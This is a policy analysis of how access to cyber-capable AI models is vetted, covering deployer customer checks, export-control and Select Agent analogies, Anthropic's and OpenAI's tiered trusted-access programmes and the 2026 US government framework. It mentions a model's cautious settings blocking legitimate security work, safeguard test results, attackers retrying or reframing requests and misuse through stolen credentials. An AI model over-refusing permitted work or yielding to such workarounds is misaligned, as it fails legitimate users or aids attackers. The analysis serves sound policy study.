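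An AI developer can deal with unseen customers in three ways. The deployer can pass on their identities, an outside examiner can certify the deployer's customer checks, or the developer can monitor what the model is doing.

If deployers pass on customers' identities, the developer can compare customers across deployers and notice when someone expelled by one signs up with another. This doesn't stop a customer who has valid documents but intends to misuse the model. The loss of privacy is also large, since the developer receives the customer list of a company it may compete with, and every extra copy of a passport or business record could be stolen. An independent body could reduce this loss by using a secret key to turn each verified identity into a code that is the same at every deployer. The developer could then block a code everywhere without learning the customer's name. The key must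 stay secret, because otherwise anyone could compute the codes for a list of known companies and look for matches.

With certified checks, the deployer keeps customers' names and the examiner sees only a sample of files. This is the most private method, but also the easiest for a deployer to game, because the certificate covers only its behaviour during the examination. Similarly, the new chip rule requires suppliers to obtain information about a data centre's customer checks, but not necessarily to vet each customer themselves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. An AI scheme could likewise treat a deployer's refusal to explain its checks as a failed check.

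Monitoring how the model is used can catch misuse from accounts that passed vetting, including those stolen from honest customers. It is also the most intrusive method. In security work, prompts may contain a client's private code and descriptions of unrepaired flaws. Even with monitoring, the developer can't tell an authorised test from an attack unless it knows who owns the target.

A sensible approach would combine certified customer checks with automated monitoring, and the deployer would confirm that the customer has the right to test each target. The deployer would reveal a customer's identity only when the monitoring found something serious. The developer would learn less about its competitors' business than under Anthropic's rule on retaining prompts, though it would have to trust the automated system to flag the right cases for human review.

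### What happens when the checks make mistakes

An example with invented numbers shows how much these choices matter. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply, 100 of them malicious, and the checks stop 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly reject 5% of the others. The scheme then admits 10 malicious and 9,405 legitimate applicants, and refuses 495 legitimate ones.

The checks have cut the malicious share from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 of those admitted. But 495 of the 585 organisations refused, about 85%, did nothing wrong. Refusal is therefore weak evidence against an applicant, and the scheme needs a way to appeal.

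Some appeals are also decided wrongly. If the appeals process clears 80% of the legitimate organisations that were refused and 10% of the malicious ones, it admits 396 more legitimate organisations and nine more malicious ones, nearly doubling the number of malicious organisations with access from 10 to 19. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each malicious organisation can do with the model, so a scheme can be more generous with appeals for code scanning than for writing exploits.

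In these figures, every applicant is a vetted user. Now suppose that one of the legitimate organisations is a deployer, and that 5,000 customers apply to it, 1% of them malicious. If the deployer's checks are as good as the developer's, they stop 45 of the 50 malicious customers and let in five. If they stop only half, this one careless deployer lets in 25, more than twice as many as the 10 malicious organisations that got past the developer. A malicious deployer can admit whomever it likes.

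With *N* deployers, *n* applicants at each, a malicious share *m* and a share *s* of malicious applicants stopped, the number that get through is:

*N* × *n* × *m* × (1 − *s*)

For 100 such deployers whose checks stop 90% of attackers, the formula gives 100 × 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 500 attackers who get through. It assumes that each customer applies only once. An attacker refused by one deployer can try the next, and if each independently stops 90% of attackers, the chance of getting in somewhere after *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 65% after ten attempts. Sharing refusals between deployers would reduce this chance, but it would also spread any mistake about an honest customer to every deployer.

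What malicious customers receive matters as much as how many get in. One that can send its own requests to the model is much more dangerous than one that gets only a report on a network it has proved it owns. OpenAI's partner programme gives customers findings instead of raw access, which limits the harm from a failed customer check. This protection depends on the deployer checking who owns the network.

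### The Validated End-User programme in practice

The general VEU programme covers companies in China and India, and some of its approvals date from 2007. Each approval names a company, the goods it may receive and the sites where it may use them. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part in the review. A company that fails can still apply for ordinary licences, and under the Federal Register text a refusal creates no new licence requirement. An AI scheme could copy this, so that the 495 honest applicants in the example could still seek access to the model through a slower, case-by-case process.

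Friedman and O'Casey (2024) report in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that BIS also ended three companies' approvals in December 2024, as part of a rule on advanced chip production that added 140 organisations to its main trade blacklist. BIS revoked more approvals in 2025 through *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*. These removals show that the government can withdraw approval, but they are weaker evidence that the checks detect misconduct, because Washington was also tightening its policy towards the Chinese chip industry.

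The data-centre version was stricter. An approved operator could move its chips within the country only to another of its own authorised sites. The examiners also considered whether the host country's government had given assurances about safe use, and the applicant had to ask that government to negotiate them with Washington. A small company with excellent security could still fail if its government declined to negotiate. BIS expected only about ten applications. It also planned to publish the name and location of each approved data centre, which would let suppliers and customers confirm its status.

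The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided validated end-user (VEU) approvals into two kinds. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that "universal" VEUs, from the US and certain allied countries, could build data centres almost anywhere with one authorisation. "National" VEUs, from a wider group of countries, needed authorisation for specific locations. The BIS notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* describes an intensive review of national applicants by several agencies. According to BIS's evidence list, only national applicants had to supply customer lists and show that they could verify the chips hadn't left the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

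BIS announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it never did. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The November 2026 rule rescinded the Diffusion Rule, and Holland & Knight reports that it also removed the data-centre VEU authorisation. The data-centre programme had existed for about two years, so its text is more useful for writing checks than its record is for judging whether they work.

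The new rule still uses pre-approval in some places. It requires licences for chips going to the United Arab Emirates but exempts transactions that involve only certain pre-approved organisations. Elsewhere, suppliers now do more of the checking and have to ask data centres about their customers.

The new rule also applies after chips are sold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre may need a licence if it later starts providing enough computing power to restricted companies, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days to get a licence.

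BIS now says that some of these rentals were already illegal under a 2023 rule. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A data centre that relied on that advice may now be accused over rentals it thought were lawful. A trusted-deployer scheme can avoid this by stating from the start whether its limits apply to customers and to their customers.

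### The Select Agent Program

The US Select Agent Program controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it. A laboratory must register before holding a listed agent, name a responsible official, keep inventories and access records, and accept inspections. Registration lasts at most three years.

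The programme also checks individuals, which goes further than approving a company and leaving it to choose its staff. The FBI checks criminal, immigration and other records for each person who will have access, and the law bars some people, including those under indictment for serious crimes. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether each person is suitable before granting access, and keep assessing them afterwards.

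A registered laboratory can transfer an agent to a customer only with the government's prior approval, and the customer normally has to be registered for that agent too. This largely removes the problem of unseen customers, but it works because only a few hundred organisations take part. A deployer with 5,000 customers would find it very hard to operate under such a rule, except perhaps for its most dangerous functions.

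The programme still had a serious failure. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending live anthrax to dozens of laboratories for about a decade, believing the samples were dead. The transfer rules don't cover killed samples, so the system depended on Dugway's own judgement that they were dead. A developer is in a similar position when a deployer promises to remove dangerous details from the model's findings before customers see them, so the developer should test samples of what customers receive.

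An approved insider is harder to guard against. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Stricter rules on possessing these agents came after the attacks, so the case is not a failure of today's programme. But if the FBI was right, the attacker had a legitimate reason to handle anthrax in his job, and a check on his employer would not have stopped him.

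Inspectors can also have conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that the programme was not structurally independent of some of the laboratories it oversaw, because both agencies that ran it had laboratories of their own. The office also found that inspections might not target the highest-risk activities. A developer that certifies deployers while selling a competing service has a similar conflict.

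### Misuse through a legitimate customer's account

People have already misused AI services through legitimate customers' accounts. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service and reselling that access. Microsoft said people used this access to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The service was an ordinary commercial one, so the case doesn't show how often people abuse restricted programmes.

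The customers were real companies, so a closer look at their ownership or purpose would have found nothing wrong. Stronger protection of credentials might have kept the group out, and monitoring could have revealed a change in how an account was being used. If the stolen credentials belonged to a deployer with thousands of customers, a thief's requests would be harder to spot among theirs, and cutting off the account would interrupt service to all of them. Developers can limit both problems by requiring deployers to use separate credentials for each customer, which lets developers suspend one customer without cutting off the rest.

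## When the developer chooses: the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI each built a validation process in 2026. Each company writes the admission rules for its own models and examines the applicants, although the US government became increasingly involved from the middle of the year.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.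 A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

Reports of the project's size differ because some count only the June expansion and others count all partners. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 partners in addition to its "roughly 50 initial partners", which were the launch partners and the 40-odd others. That makes about 200 in total, the figure also given by Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* puts the total at "more than 200 companies and governments". The public bodies include NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). These figures count organisations Anthropic had selected, and some may not have been using the model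 yet, because each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, but requests for high-risk help with hacking or biology went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer blocks. An Anthropic product manager told Axios that Fable's cautious settings would also divert some legitimate security work.

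Anthropic has kept this split. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page as of November, confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. It also shows that the Mythos name is a poor guide to which model is best at hacking. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers could therefore buy the higher-scoring model, but only with its safeguards on. A scheme that restricted models by name would have missed the risk from Opus 5.5 without safeguards, so its rules need to cover safeguard settings.

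The price of Mythos has also fallen by about two-thirds since the Preview, so a small security firm may now find it harder to get access to the model than to pay for it. Version 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A company that feeds in 100 million tokens of code and gets 10 million back would pay $1,200 instead of $3,750.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In June, Axios reported that Anthropic was working on a formal trusted-access programme but had given no date for it. Anthropic already ran a smaller scheme, the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), which security professionals could apply to for free to get fewer blocks when using Opus and Sonnet models. The CVP did not include Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the CVP and Glasswing into one programme with three tiers, introduced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

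The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can apply. Red Team Access adds exploit development and penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

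Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new approval for the models they already use. A new applicant must prove that it is authorised to test such systems and must list what it can't do with Red Team Access. A software company that joined Glasswing to scan its own code would probably struggle to meet that standard today.

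Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page current in early December, sets out the admission rules. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one public credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates, and can supply a client reference or a redacted document from recent work.

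Applicants also vouch for their own security. At the Defense level, they confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and that, at least every seven days, they replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model. Red Team applicants must also confirm background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic can enforce some of this, since a workspace on its developer console stays inactive until its API key settings comply. It can't enforce background checks this way, so it relies mainly on the applicant's word for them.

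Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to members too, with some exemptions. The company plans to let eligible organisations store the retained data in cloud accounts they control while automated monitoring continues.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. An applicant that qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anybody outside the company. It can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

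Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Opus 5.5 ten attack scenarios, with five attempts at each. Without CVP access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that this success rate is practically the same as with no safeguards.

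The four successes matter because a malicious Defense user could keep trying, though repeated blocks should also attract attention. Anthropic still blocks some actions in the Red Team tier, such as deploying ransomware, but the safeguards prevented nothing in this test. Protection in that tier depends almost entirely on choosing members well and noticing misuse afterwards.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

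OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company later added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they were defenders. Early participants included Bank of America, Citi and Cisco, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer requests, to the American and British government AI institutes for testing.

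Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cyber-defence programme, followed in May. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils "Daybreak"* describes the three levels of GPT-5.5 it offered at first: the ordinary model, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing. Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak and is called Daybreak Access.

Since August, Daybreak Access has had two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue removes the system-level blocks from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves in place the refusals OpenAI trained into them. Red provides models that OpenAI trained separately for security work, which refuse much less. Anthropic's tiers, by contrast, all use the same models with different safeguards.

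OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, complied with 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

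So Blue was hardly different from no special access for advanced offensive work. But in another OpenAI test, which asked models to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol with Blue access did best within the standard step limit. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on some other exploit tasks and worse at writing up vulnerabilities. Red's main advantage may therefore be fewer refusals rather than greater skill, and what Blue users can get may depend on how they present a request.

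The strictest limits apply to the newest models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the August changes came days after OpenAI delayed Astra, its next model, because safety tests had shown "Critical" hacking abilities, a higher risk level than the "High" rating OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber.

As of mid-November, Blue users could use GPT-6 Astra only with its standard safeguards, though they could get fewer refusals from two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An organisation needed Red access to get fewer refusals from Astra, and a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that accepts requests only from approved internet addresses. OpenAI planned to offer Astra with fewer refusals to Blue users later.

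Individuals need a paid plan, a government ID and a know-your-customer check, the identity check banks run on new clients. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported a 1 September deadline for the key requirement, but OpenAI's later guidance gives existing users until 1 October. Users who turn off the required account security can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

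Organisations complete an intake form and accept a contract addendum. Their answers become part of the contract with OpenAI, so a false statement about how they will use the model could be a breach.

OpenAI says it monitors use, but it handles data retention separately. Organisations with an agreement that OpenAI will not store their data can apply to keep that agreement. This helps explain why both Daybreak tiers are available through Amazon's Bedrock (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026), while most CVP members can't use their access there. Anthropic normally requires human review of safety warnings, which Bedrock doesn't yet support.

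| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak Access |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red |
| What a higher tier adds | Fewer blocks on the same models | Specially trained models and fewer refusals |
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Eligible with a paid plan and a physical security key |
| Identity check | Photo ID and perhaps a selfie; registration details for organisations | Government ID and know-your-customer check; intake form for organisations |
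| Permitted targets | The member's own systems and others it has authority to test | Systems the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test |
| Price and credits | $8 and $40 per million tokens for Mythos 5.2; up to $100 million in credits at Glasswing's launch | Paid plan for individuals |
| Monitoring | 30-day data retention by default, with exemptions | Monitoring, with separate data-retention settings |
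| Serving customers | Separate approval for each service | Separate partner programme |
| Time to a decision | Target of two days for Defense and two weeks for Red Team | No fixed target |
| After a refusal | Reapply after seven days | Another attempt if OpenAI offers one; support staff can't change or explain the result |

### Who may serve customers

Acceptance into the CVP makes an organisation a vetted user, even if it sells security products. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a security company whose research and engineering teams planned to use the access themselves. Anthropic's default permission covers a member's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent research into other companies' flaws.

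To become a trusted deployer, a member must register each service or product it wants to offer. Anthropic accepts two kinds. In a managed service, the deployer's staff use Claude and give the customer finished work they have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, and it can expel a member that serves customers without approval. OpenAI's partner programme also withholds raw access from customers.

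In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced work with security vendors to build Mythos 5 into their products on similar terms. Anthropic also added the model to Claude Security, its own code-scanning product.

Admission can help a company commercially before its customers benefit from the model. Elisity, which sells tools that divide networks into isolated zones, advertised itself as the first vendor in its field to announce that it was in the CVP. The security company Escape announced its admission to OpenAI's programme one day and to Anthropic's the next. Buyers may take these announcements as endorsements, although Anthropic reviews how a company intends to use Claude, not how good its products are.

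### What defenders have found and fixed

The best-known result comes from Anthropic, which says Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. People have so far rated more than 33,000 of the total as high or critical severity.

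Anthropic compiled the partner figure from 33 reports, and the partners sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher. With about 200 partners, 33 reports would represent roughly one in six, so the estimate roughly fits the assumption that the other partners found about as much. That assumption may be too generous, because partners with impressive results had more reason to report them. Since the partners were checking their own systems, outsiders can't easily verify the count.

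Far fewer fixes have followed. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches released, or about one for every 14 vulnerabilities. The ratio is rough, since one patch can fix several flaws. But security experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also see repair as the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" through Glasswing. That day it launched free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help protect critical infrastructure.

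OpenAI has published fewer totals, but one of its results is easier to check. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine. Google fixed the problem and gave it a public number, CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI also claims to have found more than 400 serious flaws in the core of a popular operating system. As of August, it had not named the system because it was still working with partners on disclosure and repairs.

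In an outside check on what the models can do, Epoch AI compared about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. This supports Anthropic's reason for restricting the model, but neither this finding nor the vulnerability counts show that giving it to selected defenders reduced the number of successful attacks. A better test would compare break-ins at members with those at similar organisations outside the programme, while allowing for the good security that members needed to get in.

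### Should the developer decide?

The strongest reason to let developers choose is that they know their models best. Anthropic could measure what each tier unlocked before opening it, and OpenAI could see that its first specialised model still refused too many requests. An outside body would need deep access to the models and a technical staff to do the same.

Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic opened general applications for access to Mythos six months after announcing it, probably sooner than a legislature could have created a licensing system. But the delay left firms outside the launch group less time to prepare. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. On that forecast, the launch partners had about eight to fourteen months to prepare, while a firm admitted in October had only two to eight.

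A developer that admits a criminal may face lawsuits and lose customers, which gives it a good reason to check applicants carefully. But it loses very little by turning away an honest firm, so it may prefer large, familiar applicants even when a small one is just as safe.

Critics are more concerned about who gains from the choice. Axios called the two companies "kingmakers" because security firms now compete partly on access to models. It reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access, it said, also let both developers make money from their strongest models as they considered going public. Lobbying favours firms that already have contacts at the developer or can afford to pursue them. However, Axios treated the effect on competition as something to watch and did not identify a firm that had lost business because it was refused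 access.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, published in April by the policy institute IAPS, fairly described Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. That criticism is weaker now that small firms and individual researchers can apply under published rules. But the programmes may still be far too small. In June, when Anthropic had selected about 200 organisations, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools.

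The lack of outside review is harder to defend. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or tell the applicant which check it failed. OpenAI once discovered a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but did not promise to readmit them. Keeping some checks secret is reasonable, because a detailed explanation could teach an attacker how to pass, but an independent reviewer could still see the evidence in confidence and correct mistakes.

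Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of large security project, but did not say whether that body would decide who gets access. By July, however, both companies needed US government approval for their partner lists, according to CNBC's sources cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), although the White House called participation voluntary. A company rejected without explanation may therefore not know whether the developer or the government turned it down.

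## When the government chooses: the United States in 2026

The US government's formal role in these decisions began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which describes a voluntary process. But ten days later the administration used export controls, which the order doesn't mention, and Anthropic had to take two models offline. The administration has since written a framework for reviewing new models and choosing who gets them early, but has refused to publish it.

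### What the order sets up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to build the process in section 3. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, shares the lead with the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Together they had to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and choose a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting CISA and White House officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would not qualify.

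The voluntary part begins when a developer asks the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also jointly choose other "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else. The stated purposes of this early access are secure innovation and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for applying or appealing.

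Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to the other trusted partners, although Breaking Defense (2026) and other outlets describe them as running up to its publication. Ordinary customers therefore wait longer than those reports suggest. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for 60, everyone else would wait 90 days, which is most of the roughly four months that an open model may need to catch up in cybersecurity.

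The order also directs agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Getting covered models to these operators probably depends on admitting deployers that serve them.

Nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. On the day of signing, the White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. PBS quoted Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about the order's vague description of how models would be chosen.

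The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified tests with the EU AI Act, whose risk classification criteria are public. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers have little chance of challenging a designation because the record is classified and the order defines no standard.

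The order doesn't oblige developers to hand over unreleased models. Breaking Defense argues that nobody can opt out of the NSA's role, which is true in the sense that the NSA must build its tests whether or not developers cooperate. It could presumably also run them on any model already on sale.

### The June restrictions

On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, ordered the company to cut off access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", in the words quoted by The National. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain why the order covered people already in the country.

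Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, reports in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that BIS gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply and had never used this authority for such a purpose before. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, including Americans. A developer usually can't tell a user's nationality from a login, and it is even harder to tell from a request that comes through a deployer, so blocking users by nationality may have been impossible in that time.

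Anthropic said the department had mentioned only a vague risk that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director to object. The most specific criticism came from Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. He had read an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also present. Stamos works for an AI security company, and he may not have seen any intelligence the government had. But if he was right about the public evidence, the directive mostly deprived defenders of a tool when attackers could already use equivalent ones.

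In late June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of trusted partners, whose names it did not disclose. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, BIS lifted the controls on both models.

By then OpenAI had also accepted a restriction. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, without naming them. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with the Commerce Secretary two days before. OpenAI said the model did not cross its own risk threshold but acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider release "in the coming weeks" and said this kind of government process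 should not become "the long-term default". By August GPT-5.6 Sol was one of its general models.

The classified threshold and the framework weren't due until 1 August, so officials had no settled rules when they approved customers in June. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how the finished process works.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had supported the administration's light approach to AI. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, complained that federal policy had gone "from implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque" within weeks. The policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer saw the shift as a significant step towards central control of advanced computing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, agreed that Mythos had serious cyber capabilities but warned against abandoning a strategy of fast innovation.

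### The framework

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that the three companies sent back joint edits. The administration then finished the framework on time.

On 4 August officials went through the final version with staff from a handful of companies, including those three and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, and that smaller laboratories feared it would favour the large ones. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials had told the companies they would not publish the text but planned a public event to promote it.

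The order describes what the framework should contain. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) lists rules that apply while the government has a model, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, untrustworthy insiders, intellectual property and nondisclosure, along with provisions on trusted partners.

All the more specific details come from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, and that the text doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". According to other reports collected in Protect Democracy's memorandum, officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logged all access, and even the developer's employees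 would face restrictions on using it. If these details are accurate, a review could delay the developer's internal research as well as its sales.

The leaks are also consistent in saying that the framework exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who confirm the exemption. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text explicitly states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. A voluntary American scheme would have little influence over the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models. But Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

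The exemption is odd because it leaves out open-weight models, for which a check before release matters most, since nobody can recall published weights. The government reviews only closed models, whose release is easier to reverse. This gap is more serious because open models lag closed ones by only a short time.

### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The White House science office soon made the first release, of 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out. The pages showed little except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

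In September the two sides reached an agreement and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October ONCD replied for the four bodies that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. The reply did include an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes in detail:

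| Records | Pages | Dates | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

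The government's claim about the framework is surprising because the national security exemption protects classified information, and the order classified only the tests and the threshold. On 3 August a White House official seemed to treat the framework as unclassified, telling Axios that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified all or part of the framework without announcing it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

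The index also doesn't list the terms that AI companies accept when they participate in GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the order created to coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. Protect Democracy had asked for those terms. Without them, a company that uses a restricted model to find software flaws can't read in advance what the clearinghouse would expect of it. The White House announced GOLD EAGLE on 14 July without naming its members.

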